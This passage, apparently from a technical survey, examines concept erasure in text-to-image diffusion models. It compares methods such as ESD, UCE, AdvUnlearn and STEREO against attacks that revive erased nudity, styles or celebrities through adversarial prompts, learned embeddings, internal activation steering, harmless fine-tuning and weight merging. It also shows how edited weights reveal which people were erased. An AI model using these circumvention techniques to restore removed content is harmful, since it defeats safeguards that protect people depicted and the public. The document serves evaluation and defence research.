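The number of test pictures limits what the developer can claim. If none of 100 pictures shows the target, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 pictures with no failures. People should check every picture the detector flags, because a 3% false-alarm rate would produce about 90 false alarms in a test of that size. They should also check a sample of the pictures it passes, because it may have missed the target in some of them.

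## Testing with adversarial prompts and training to resist them

A model can stop producing a removed concept for every ordinary test prompt and still produce it when a program searches for a prompt that brings it back. ESD, for example, changes the model's response to the concept's name and, because the weights are shared, to similar wordings. But the denoiser accepts many other inputs, and some of them still produce images of the concept.

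A small closed-form edit shows how this happens. The old matrix is again the identity, the target is (1, 0), the desired output is (0, 0), no concepts are preserved, and each coordinate direction has a weight of 0.1. The new matrix sends (1, 0) to about (0.09, 0), so the concept's name has lost over nine-tenths of its effect. But a longer vector in the same direction, (11, 0), is sent to exactly (1, 0), the name's old output.

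### What the tests search through

Tests differ in how much access to the model they need and in what they vary. A program with access to the model's weights can calculate how each change to an input affects the model's predictions.

| Test | Access to the erased model | What it varies | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | Queries only | Words | Prompts prepared without the model still produce the concept |
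| P4D | Weights, plus an unedited model | Words | Some text makes the erased model behave like the original |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Weights | Words | The erased model still links some text to pictures of the target |
| Concept Inversion (CCE) | Weights | A learned embedding | Some input vector produces the concept, even if no word does |
| TINA+ | Weights | Starting noise, without text | The denoiser can still complete pictures of the target |

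*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concept Inversion and tested it on seven methods from that year: ESD, UCE, Ablating Concepts, Selective Amnesia, Forget-Me-Not (which suppresses attention to the concept), negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion. On average, a classifier recognised erased objects in 9.9% of pictures when the prompt named them and in 57.9% when it used a learned embedding, compared with 77.9% for the original model. Recognition of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie rose from 8.2% with their names to 67.1% with the embedding. Fifty people rated similarity to erased artists' styles at 1.3 out of 5 with the artist's name and 3.7 with the embedding.

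Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods act more like input filters than removals. Their claim that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented" is too strong, since churches and English springers stayed at 0% after Forget-Me-Not. Learned embeddings might have produced the high recovery rates by teaching the models something new. To test this, the researchers trained one small model on all handwritten digits and another with one digit left out. Embeddings worked much worse for the missing digit, which suggests that the erased models had kept much of the information the methods were meant to remove.

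### Training against a search

The main defence is to include the search in the training. An inner search finds the input that best revives the concept, and an outer step erases the concept for that input:

min over θ: L_erase(θ, c*), where c* minimises ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_old(z_t, t, c_target)‖²

Here θ stands for the weights being trained, and c ranges over inputs close to the target prompt. Suppose the original model predicted 0.5 for the concept. After ESD, the edited model predicts −0.1 for the name but 0.45 for some other input. The inner search selects the second input because its squared error is 0.0025 instead of 0.36. The outer step then trains the model to predict −0.1 for that input too, and the search starts again. Researchers call this a min-max objective when the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. The version above is slightly more general because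 each side has a separate loss.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, built AdvUnlearn on this objective, with ESD's loss in the outer step. The table shows how often UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 100% | 16.7 |
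| ESD | Denoiser | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD with the search | Denoiser | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| Same, with preserved prompts | Denoiser | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn (search and preserved prompts) | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

Adding the search to ESD damaged ordinary pictures. The researchers therefore had a language model select 243 harmless prompts, such as requests for a photo of a common object, and penalised changes in the image generator's predictions for them. This repaired the pictures but lost most of the added robustness. Training the text encoder instead gave a much better compromise, presumably because every prompt passes through it. Removing nudity required training many of the encoder's layers, but the first layer was enough for styles and objects.

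The 1,000 updates took about 22 hours in total, or 79 seconds each, because the search needed 30 steps per update. A one-step search cut the total to about three and a half hours but raised attack success to 28.9%. The finished encoder also works in other models that use the same kind of encoder. It lowered attack success from 95.7% to 16.2% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the drop was smaller in DreamShaper, a personalised model, from 90.1% to 61.3%.

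### Solving both steps with formulas

RECE, from Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, replaces both steps with closed-form solutions. It starts with a UCE edit and looks for the vector c′ that gives the edited matrices the same outputs as the concept's vector c gave the original ones:

min over c′: Σ ‖W_new c′ − W_old c‖² + λ‖c′‖²

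The sum covers the key and value matrices of all cross-attention layers, and the solution is

c′ = (λI + Σ W_newᵀW_new)⁻¹(Σ W_newᵀW_old)c

In the small example, λ = 0 gives the vector (11, 0). RECE then erases this vector with UCE's formula, which shrinks the response to (1, 0) from 0.09 to less than 0.0001. But a long vector counts heavily in a least-squares fit and can outweigh the concepts to preserve. The λ term limits this damage by keeping c′ short.

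For nudity, Gong and colleagues repeat the two steps for three rounds. After that, the vectors they find no longer produce nudity, and erasing them only harms ordinary pictures. The whole edit took 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 for UCE. It lowered Ring-A-Bell's success rate from 33.1% to 13.4%, but UnlearnDiffAtk's only from 79.6% to 65.5%.

The model's biases also affect the search. Stable Diffusion drew almost only women for the prompt "nudity", so the vectors that RECE found mostly represented female nudity. On the I2P prompts, detections of female body parts fell by 96% (from 204 to 8), while detections of male body parts fell by 82% (from 56 to 10).

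### Searching through embeddings

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small eraser module against learned adversarial prompts. Another loss limits the eraser's effect to the target concept.

STEREO alternates between erasing the concept and learning an embedding that brings it back. A separate final stage then suppresses what this search found. STEREO therefore trains directly against the kind of input that Concept Inversion uses. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed STEREO with two rounds, each with 200 erasure updates and 3,000 embedding updates, and a final stage of another 200 updates.

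Much of the computing time in these methods goes to the search, as *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) explains. To judge whether an input c represents the target, a program adds noise n to a picture of the target and measures the model's error in predicting that noise, ‖n − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖². A reliable judgement requires averaging this error over many noise samples and denoising steps, and the search has to repeat the process for every small change to c. Using one sample is faster but finds inputs that represent the target poorly.

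Their method, S-GRACE, uses one sample and adds a hint from the original text encoder T:

‖n − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² + λ(1 − sim(T(c_target), T(c)))

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The second term keeps the search close to the target's meaning. S-GRACE then trains a copy of the encoder, T_new, to minimise

1 + sim(T(c_target), T_new(c)) + α(1 − sim(T(c), T_new(c))) + β‖T(p) − T_new(p)‖²

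The first part pushes the input c away from the target's old meaning. The α term keeps c near its own old meaning, so that it turns into something related. The β term preserves prompts p, which come from a language model. This loss doesn't involve the denoiser, so erasure is fast.

Yin and colleagues compared the methods on nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, in part with figures from earlier papers:

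| | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept Inversion | FID | CLIP score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | 14.1 | 31.3 | – |
| ESD | 75.0% | 26.1% | 80.0% | – | 14.4 | 30.1 | 40 |
| RECE | 64.8% | 13.4% | 65.5% | – | 14.5 | 31.0 | under 1 |
| Receler | 31.2% | 1.1% | 42.3% | – | 14.1 | 31.0 | 90 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19.7% | 16.9% | 21.1% | 57.8% | 15.0 | 29.3 | 1,170 |
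| STEREO | 29.6% | 7.8% | 31.0% | 5.6% | 15.7 | 30.2 | 40 |
| S-GRACE | 14.8% | 5.6% | 12.7% | 59.9% | 15.0 | 29.4 | 4 |

S-GRACE is fast and resists searches over words well, but Concept Inversion still recovers nudity in most cases. Only STEREO, which trained against embeddings like those Concept Inversion finds, resists this attack. UnlearnDiffAtk also succeeded against S-GRACE in 37.6% of cases for violence and 73.5% for illegal activity. These concepts are broad, and S-GRACE's inner search kept finding inputs that represented them poorly, so the outer step erased the wrong thing.

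### Choosing a better target

The training target may matter as much as the search. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the noise predictions for "nudity" and four related words. Erasing "nudity" with ESD clearly changed the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" but had little effect on those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". They argue that one word can be far from the centre of its concept.

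AEGIS therefore learns two inputs. The first, c*, is the usual adversarial input. The second, c′, replaces the concept's name in ESD's target:

target = e0 − η(e_c′ − e0)

The search picks a c′ for which the original model's prediction is close to both models' predictions for the concept's name. An appendix describes the opposite aim, but the formula and the pseudocode both match the aim given here. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 8.5% of cases with this learned target and 52.1% without it.

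To protect other concepts, AEGIS penalises the distance between the new and old weights, which requires no list of preserved prompts. Let g_e be the gradient of the erasure loss and g_r the gradient of this penalty. If their dot product is negative, the erasure step would move the weights further from the original, and AEGIS replaces g_e with

g = g_e − ω(g_e·g_r/‖g_r‖²)g_r

For g_e = (1, 0), g_r = (−1, 1) and ω = 1, the result is (0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to g_r. The step still reduces the erasure loss but, to a first approximation, no longer increases the distance. AEGIS starts with ω = 0, so that the model can change at all, and adjusts ω during training.

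AEGIS makes 1,000 updates with one search step each, so its search is much shorter than AdvUnlearn's. FID rose from 16.7 to 17.4 after AEGIS erased nudity. Protection was weaker on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 26.8% of cases with AEGIS and 58.5% with AdvUnlearn. The main tests used only attacks that search over words, so they don't show whether AEGIS resists learned embeddings.

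### Training on edited pictures

VisualErase trains on pairs of pictures instead of using an adversarial search. For each picture showing the target, the developer makes an edited version without it, such as a realistic version of a Van Gogh-style picture or the same scene with a different face. The developer then trains the model to turn a noisy version of the original picture into the edited one.

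The noisy latent is z_t = α_t z_src + σ_t ε, where z_src is the encoded source picture and α_t and σ_t set the amounts of picture and noise. A noise prediction ε̂ implies that the clean picture is (z_t − σ_t ε̂)/α_t. Setting this equal to the counterpart z_ref gives the training target

ε_target = (z_t − α_t z_ref)/σ_t

If α_t = 0.8, σ_t = 0.6, z_src = 1, z_ref = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, then z_t is 0.92 and the target is about 0.87. The model learns to overestimate the noise by just enough that denoising gives 0.5 instead of 1.

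Xiang and colleagues train this target with both the picture's caption and an empty prompt. An additional loss keeps the predictions for noisy counterparts close to the original model's. For Van Gogh's style, the TINA+ attack still succeeded 66% of the time after training with captions alone. Adding the empty prompt lowered that rate to 0% but worsened FID to 22.0. The additional loss improved FID to 14.7, close to the original model's 14.0.

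All seven attacks in the main test failed to recover Van Gogh's style from VisualErase. TINA+ recovered it from AdvUnlearn in 68% of cases and from STEREO in 46%. It recovered Taylor Swift's likeness from STEREO in 94% of cases and from VisualErase in 6%. Training VisualErase took 14.2 minutes on an H100 graphics card, compared with 30.0 for STEREO, but neither figure includes the time spent preparing the pictures.

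As with other inversion tests, a success with TINA+ doesn't prove that the model has kept the concept. A failure doesn't prove that the concept is gone, since a model that turns noisy Van Gogh-style pictures into realistic ones probably still responds to the style in some way.

### Why the papers disagree

The success rates depend heavily on who measures them. The table shows results for UnlearnDiffAtk and nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with two different judges in the last two columns:

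| | Yin and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues, NudeNet | Xiang and colleagues, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 80.0% | 73.2% | 76.1% | 5.6% |
| RECE | 65.5% | 72.5% | 63.4% | 2.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.1% | 64.8% | 23.2% | 0.7% |
| STEREO | 31.0% | 14.1% | 25.4% | 0.0% |
| VisualErase | – | – | 30.5% | 0.0% |

Li's group used the denoiser version of AdvUnlearn, which explains its high figure. However, they list that figure beside the FID and CLIP score of the text-encoder version, so the table's results for AdvUnlearn come from two different models.

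The stricter judge counts only clearly recognisable explicit anatomy. Xiang's group introduced it because NudeNet, a common nudity detector, also flagged clothed people, armour and blurred shapes. On 83 labelled pictures, the stricter judge raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 positive ones. VisualErase does worse than AdvUnlearn and STEREO when NudeNet is used, but ties for first with the stricter judge. NudeNet's false alarms are a good reason to distrust it, but the stricter judge missed about a fifth of the positive pictures, so a score of 0% doesn't mean that no nudity appeared.

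### Does robustness have to cost quality?

Ruining a model's image quality is an easy way to make it resist adversarial prompts. When Yin's group switched off either the α or the β term in S-GRACE, UnlearnDiffAtk never succeeded, but FID rose from 15 to about 90. Attack success rates are therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of the quality of the model's other images.

Removing a narrow concept need not reduce overall quality much. S-GRACE resisted all three searches over words for Van Gogh, with an FID of 13.9 and a CLIP score of 31.2, compared with 14.1 and 31.3 for the original model. Removing nudity reduced quality more, lowering S-GRACE's CLIP score by almost two points. Doubling the number of inputs per search changed more of the content related to nudity and worsened FID by about one point, but lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success only from 12.7% to 12.0%.

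These measures mostly miss damage to concepts similar to the target. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* argues that robust methods can preserve general content but still damage similar concepts, such as Will Smith when the target is Barack Obama. It attributes the damage mainly to the erasure step, which robust methods adopted from earlier methods. The side-effects study by Saha's group, described earlier, supports this, since AdvUnlearn preserved other concepts about as well as ESD did. Better erasure steps may therefore reduce the damage, but the proven lower limit suggests that some will remain when the target overlaps with what the developer wants to keep.

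### Known attacks and new ones

A failed attack shows only that one search, with a limited number of attempts, didn't find a working input. AdvUnlearn resisted most searches over words but did much worse against learned embeddings. STEREO also resisted learned embeddings, but not TINA+, an attack that doesn't use text.

An attack may also fail because it doesn't suit the defence. Pham's group could not get past negative prompts with standard learned embeddings. When they adapted the search to how negative prompts work, they recovered objects in 76.2% of pictures, a higher rate than against any method that changed the weights. A developer should therefore ask someone who knows how the defence works to design an attack against it. Running several existing attacks reveals less than it seems to, because some, such as P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, work in much the same way.

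Small tests can also miss failures. The evaluation of Van Gogh's style used 50 cases for UnlearnDiffAtk, and even if no attack succeeds in 50 cases, the true success rate could be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. A rate that low may be acceptable for a closed service that also uses filters and account suspensions.

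## Whether the concept is still in the model, and how it returns

A model that no longer draws a concept may have lost the ability, or it may still be able to draw the concept when given a different input. The difference matters most for open-weight models, which users can train further, because reviving an ability is probably easier than teaching a new one.

### Where a model stores concepts

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looked for the parts of Stable Diffusion that hold objects, styles, colours and actions. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same caption. The first run is normal. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vector of the key word, such as "Van Gogh", so the style disappears. The third repeats the second, except that one layer receives the activations it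 had in the first run. If the style returns, that layer carries enough information to produce it.

In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer passed this test, at the last token of the concept's name. A closed-form edit of one matrix in that layer took less than a second and removed the styles of up to 50 artists. The same edit in the other eleven layers had no effect.

In the denoiser, by contrast, layers throughout the network could restore a concept, and much of the information was in self-attention and convolutional layers, not cross-attention. Some layers could restore the picture even when the researchers had added noise to the whole prompt. The denoiser can therefore draw a concept without receiving its name if the right activity arises inside it some other way.

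The finding about the text encoder did not hold for all later models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found no such single layer in SD-XL or DeepFloyd, whose text encoders differ from Stable Diffusion's. In another test, they gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the concept and all other layers the original prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers controlled style. In SD-XL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers controlled style and five others controlled objects. In DeepFloyd, the location changed with the prompt.

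The two studies' findings on cross-attention seem to conflict because their tests measure different things. Restoring one layer shows whether that layer alone can bring a concept back. Swapping the prompt shows whether the image depends on the word at that point. A word can take effect in a few cross-attention layers while the rest of the network produces the image.

Transformers vary more in how widely they spread a concept across their blocks. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly a concept's words influenced the image in each block, then gave the most influential blocks a neutral prompt to check the result. SANA concentrated its knowledge in a few blocks, while PixArt-α spread it more widely. In FLUX, characters, places and celebrities were more concentrated than animals. In PixArt-α, giving four of the 28 blocks a neutral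 prompt removed about 80% of the artists' styles, but removing Van Gogh's took around 12 blocks.

This can make erasure more efficient. Fine-tuning only five blocks of PixArt-α removed artists' styles about as well as fine-tuning all of them, with roughly 30% less memory and less damage to other styles. But joint attention gives a concept more paths through the network. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) warns that information left in the text tokens may re-enter the image in later blocks. According to *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025), all effective erasure methods for models such as FLUX ultimately work by suppressing attention to the concept's tokens, which is little evidence of whether the model can still draw the concept.

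### Steering away or making the concept improbable

Erasure can steer the model away from a concept when a prompt names it, or make images of the concept unlikely whatever the prompt. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* tests which of these happens with seven erasure methods, applied to ten kinds of objects and three artists' styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

One of the methods, gradient ascent, simply trains the model to do badly on pictures of the target, as Kumari's group first tried. Another, the task-vector method, fine-tunes a copy to draw the target more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

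W_new = W_old − a(W_tuned − W_old)

Here a sets the strength. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and a is 2, the new weight is 0.44.

The researchers searched for adversarial prompts and learned embeddings, as others had done, and added several probes that need no such search. In one, the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finishes the picture. Another adds extra noise after every step, so that generation can wander away from its usual path, and keeps the attempt that best matches the target. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, with unrelated concepts in the last column:

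| | Concept named | Learned embedding | Picture finished after 5 steps | Picture finished after 10 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
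| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

UCE and both versions of ESD fit the first account, since they suppress the named concept but it returns under every probe. Gradient ascent comes closest to making the concept improbable. The task-vector method and STEREO fall in between. For instance, STEREO resists a learned embedding, but when the original model runs the first ten steps, STEREO completes the concept in a fifth of the pictures.

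As with the inversion tests, completing a half-finished picture doesn't prove that the concept is still in the erased model. The comparison between methods is more informative, because all the erased models were given pictures begun by the same model. But gradient ascent and STEREO also did much worse on unrelated concepts, so some of their apparent thoroughness may be general damage.

The researchers also masked part of a picture and had each model fill it in. The classifier still recognised the object in 62% to 69% of the results, but it classified the whole picture, including the unmasked part. CLIP scores for the masked area alone are a better guide, and they fell from 29.5 for the original model to 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for the task-vector method and 22.7 for STEREO. The task-vector model, which had resisted learned embeddings, could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

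What a model draws instead of the target is another clue to whether erasure removed the concept or disrupted guidance. If guidance still pushes towards a concept that the model can no longer draw, the picture should show a closely related concept, whereas if erasure disrupts guidance itself, the picture could show almost anything. Both patterns appeared. As the strength of gradient ascent or the task vector increased, the pictures tended to settle on one replacement, while with ESD they became more varied, like pictures drawn without a prompt. This evidence is not decisive, because a method that works by steering guidance can also steer it consistently towards one replacement.

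The NeurIPS version of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* adds a probe that uses a classifier to recognise the target concept in noisy latents and push each denoising step towards it. The paper reports that this revealed traces of concepts even in models that had withstood other probes. It concludes that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept instead of removing it.

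UCE and ESD models almost never produced the target with the usual scheduler, which adds no random noise during generation, but the classifier recognised it in 13% to 21% of cases with ordinary schedulers that do add noise. An evaluation should therefore use more than one scheduler, particularly if users can choose their own.

### Reviving a concept from inside the denoiser

Causal tracing suggests a more direct test of restoring the activity that an erasure suppressed and seeing whether the concept comes back. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) do this in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* with a method called SAE-Audit, which changes neither the prompt nor the weights.

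Their starting point is pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as a cat and a dog in the same street. They find the three blocks of the original denoiser that respond most to this difference, and train a sparse autoencoder on each block's activity to split it into features. The autoencoders see only the original model during training. The researchers then score each feature by

(average difference ÷ standard deviation) × (1 − share of the difference that survives erasure)

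Suppose a feature is on average 2.0 stronger for cats than for dogs in the original model, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and only 0.2 stronger in the erased model. The original difference is 2.0 / 0.5 = 4 standard deviations, and erasure removed nine-tenths of it, so the score is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. If erasure had removed only a tenth, the score would be 0.4. For the ten highest-scoring features in each block, SAE-Audit adds the original model's differences to the erased model's activity at every step. It uses the same direction for all prompts and seeds.

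To check that any disturbance of this size would not do the same, Shi's group placed the same values on randomly chosen other features. They derived each direction from three scenes, set its strength on a fourth and tested it on a fifth. The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4, six erasure methods and 13 concepts. Eleven of the 78 combinations had too few usable test cases, often because the erasure had not worked. The table shows how often a detector found the target in the other 67:

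| | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE | SDErasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74% | 10% | 76% | 72% | 62% | 81% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | 100% | 81% |
| Truck | 96% | 79% | 62% | 71% | 34% | 80% |
| Fire hydrant | 69% | 18% | 92% | 100% | 56% | 69% |
| Van Gogh | 12% | 0% | 15% | – | – | – |
| Monet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seurat | 94% | 55% | 78% | – | 91% | 81% |
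| Kirchner | 5% | 0% | 6% | – | 6% | 15% |
| Pikachu | 9% | 3% | 0% | 21% | 6% | 25% |
| ASICS logo | 9% | 0% | 27% | – | 0% | 3% |
| Stormtrooper | 78% | 50% | 35% | – | 31% | – |
| Spider-Man | 24% | 4% | 55% | – | 3% | 33% |
| Nudity | 71% | 48% | 59% | 74% | 77% | – |

The random controls were mostly at zero and never above 14%, except for bicycles after SDErasure, where the control reached 44%. Shi's group counts a concept as recovered if the rate is at least 20 percentage points above the control and a statistical test confirms the difference. By this standard, the concept recovered in 26 of 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of 39 involving styles, characters or logos.

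Styles with low figures may still be in the model. When the researchers added the whole average difference between the paired prompts, instead of a few selected features, the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner returned in many pictures. Seurat's high figures are also doubtful, because the detector may be responding to pointillism in general.

The high figures also need caution. Shi's group ran every test with two ways of choosing the blocks, and the table shows the better result. They had also seen results from the test scenes before settling some details. When they fixed the procedure in advance and generated new pictures for cats erased with UCE, the detector found cats in only 7 of 48 (about 15%, compared with the earlier 76%), and in none of 48 with the random control. Some outputs had cat fur but no cat. Three people judged a sample of 40 pictures and found a recognisable cat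 in the requested scene in 10 of 20 with the cat direction and 1 of 20 with a random one. In a small trial on FLUX, the difference was small, with the target in 11 of 48 pictures against 8 of 48 for the control.

The main difficulty is that the direction comes from the original model, so it may carry the concept with it. It can even produce the target when the prompt doesn't mention it. The erased model may have kept its knowledge of cats and needed only the direction to trigger it, or it may have built a cat from information the direction supplied. The random controls cannot separate these explanations because they carry no information about cats. The same is true of directions for other concepts, which rarely worked. A model that never learned the target would be a better control, but a separately trained model probably represents concepts along different directions, so adding the same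 direction to it would mean little. SAE-Audit shows that the erased denoiser can still turn the right internal signal into a picture of the target, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge of the target the model itself kept.

### How harmless training brings a concept back

Fine-tuning on pictures that don't show the target avoids this difficulty, because the new pictures can't supply the concept. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, then trained the models further on pictures of other concepts of the same general kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they used 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. For most models, they trained a LoRA for 1,000 steps, much as a hobbyist might to add a new face.

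The table shows how often detectors found the erased content in Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after this training:

| | 100 celebrities | Three kinds of objects | Iron Man | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 0% → 36.7% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 0% → 10.0% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
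| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 0% → 0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

Further training almost completely undid ESD's removal of celebrities, although none of the new training pictures showed an erased person. The two methods not in the table behaved much like ESD on celebrities. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, some of them returned within 20 training steps. The researchers call this "concept resurgence". Filtered models have a similar weakness, as shown by the 8.7-point rise in unsafe output after safe fine-tuning.

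In less than 1% of prompts, an erased concept appeared when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in a picture meant to show an aeroplane. A user would have no reason to expect this.

UCE was far more stable than the other methods. Its result for 100 celebrities could reflect damage to the model, since a model edited with UCE had stopped following prompts in another test of that size. But the erased celebrities also did not return when UCE had erased only five or ten, even after full fine-tuning. Suriyakumar's group suggest that UCE is stable because it maps a name directly to a broader concept, such as "a person", in the layers where text enters the model. The results for unsafe content are not evidence of stability, because UCE had removed little of it.

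This stability doesn't hold when training targets the erased concept. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested UCE and ESD with light fine-tuning meant to reactivate erased objects, and the objects returned in convincing detail. UCE was also the method most vulnerable to learned embeddings in the probes above. A UCE edit may therefore survive a hobbyist's ordinary training but do little to stop someone who wants the concept back.

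Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, based on a simplified linear denoiser. They argue that a concept begins to return whenever the new training overlaps with the directions that the erasure cleared. Their model supports a weaker conclusion, that later training will disturb the erasure. Suppose one cleared weight is w = 0 and the noisy input is x = 0.8d + 0.6n, where d comes from the picture and n is noise with variance 1, independent of d. The loss is (wx − n)², so its gradient at w = 0 is −2 × 0.6 = −1.2, and training raises the weight. This happens even if the new pictures have nothing in that direction (d = 0), because noise covers every direction. In that case, the weight that grows back only removes noise and doesn't draw the concept. The evidence that concepts return comes from the experiments.

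Combining models can weaken an erasure without any training. Hobbyists often merge two models by averaging their weights. If one has the erased weights W + ΔW and the other has the original weights W, an equal mixture is W + ½ΔW, which keeps half the edit. After a UCE edit, each key and value for the target's name would lie halfway between the original and the anchor's. Whether the target then appears depends on the concept and the strength of the edit. A downloaded LoRA trained on the target brings the concept with it, so generating the target this way is not evidence that the erased model had kept it.

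### Making relearning harder

Some defences try to make the later training fail. IMMA, a method for protecting models before their release, rehearses the attack. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on pictures of the target, and an outer loop changes the starting weights so that this fine-tuning works badly:

max over θ: L(θ, φ*), where φ* minimises L(θ, φ)

Here θ is the released weights, φ is the weights a user adjusts, and L is the loss on pictures of the target. This resembles AdvUnlearn's min-max training, but the inner search is over weights instead of prompts. Meta-unlearning adds a similar simulation of relearning to an existing erasure method. It ties the target to related harmless concepts, so that relearning the target damages those concepts and leaves the user with a worse model.

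Such a defence prepares the weights only for particular kinds of fine-tuning over a limited number of steps. Someone who trains for longer, adjusts other layers or uses another learning rate may get past it, just as attacks without text got past defences trained against learned embeddings. A claim that a model resists relearning therefore means little unless it includes the training method, the number of pictures and steps, and the original model's results under the same training. The defence also doesn't help if the user can download the original model.

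### Edited weights can reveal what was erased

A company might erase several private people from a model at their request and keep the list confidential. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that if the original weights are public, anyone who also has the edited weights can often work out which concepts the company erased, without generating any pictures.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows why. The edit changed the identity matrix into one with rows (0, 0.75) and (0, 1), so the difference ΔW has rows (−1, 0.75) and (0, 0). For a candidate word with a vector c of length 1, the share of the change that it explains is

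‖ΔWc‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

This is 64% for the target (1, 0), 36% for the unlisted concept (0, 1) and zero for the preserved concept (0.6, 0.8). The edit has to act on the target's vector, so the edit indicates which concept was the target.

Deng's method, TRACER, combines this evidence from all the changed layers and first reduces the directions that many words share. It picks the word that explains most of the change, then repeats this on what remains until the leading candidate no longer stands out clearly from the rest. It takes seconds and can be used without knowing the erasure method.

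On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER found the exact set of erased objects in every test for ten of twelve methods, including UCE with 20 objects erased. The exceptions were ESD and ConceptPrune, at 94% for their largest sets. For models with a single erased object, it also succeeded every time against AdvUnlearn and meta-unlearning, so resistance to attack doesn't hide the target. Comparing pictures from the two models was much less effective, finding only 16% of the targets after ESD had erased five objects, even when the number of targets was given.

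TRACER can only identify a target who is on its list of candidates. It can still confirm a suspicion, and a list of public figures or local residents is easy to compile. For someone who asked to be erased because of harassment, publishing the edited weights may draw attention to the request. A service that keeps its weights private avoids this leak.

### What "removed" can mean for open weights

If anyone can train a model's weights, no erasure method can guarantee that a concept will stay out of them, because a model can learn even a concept it has never seen, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 did with Sprigatito. At best, restoring an erased concept takes as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it.

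A developer can test whether an erased concept is still in the model by measuring how much training it takes to bring it back. The developer first trains the original model on a comparable concept missing from its training data, such as a character created later, and records how many pictures and steps this takes. The developer then trains the erased model on the erased concept in the same way. If the concept returns after a tenth of the steps, much of what is needed to produce it was probably still in the model.

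For most releases, a more modest and realistic standard is that the concept does not return when ordinary users fine-tune the model for their own purposes. Developers can check this by training several LoRAs on harmless pictures similar to the target and repeating the whole evaluation after each. ESD would have failed this test for celebrities, and UCE would have passed. Without such a test, users who add a new face to a supposedly safe model can't know that they may also be restoring the faces its developer removed.

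## Stopping a model from copying its training images

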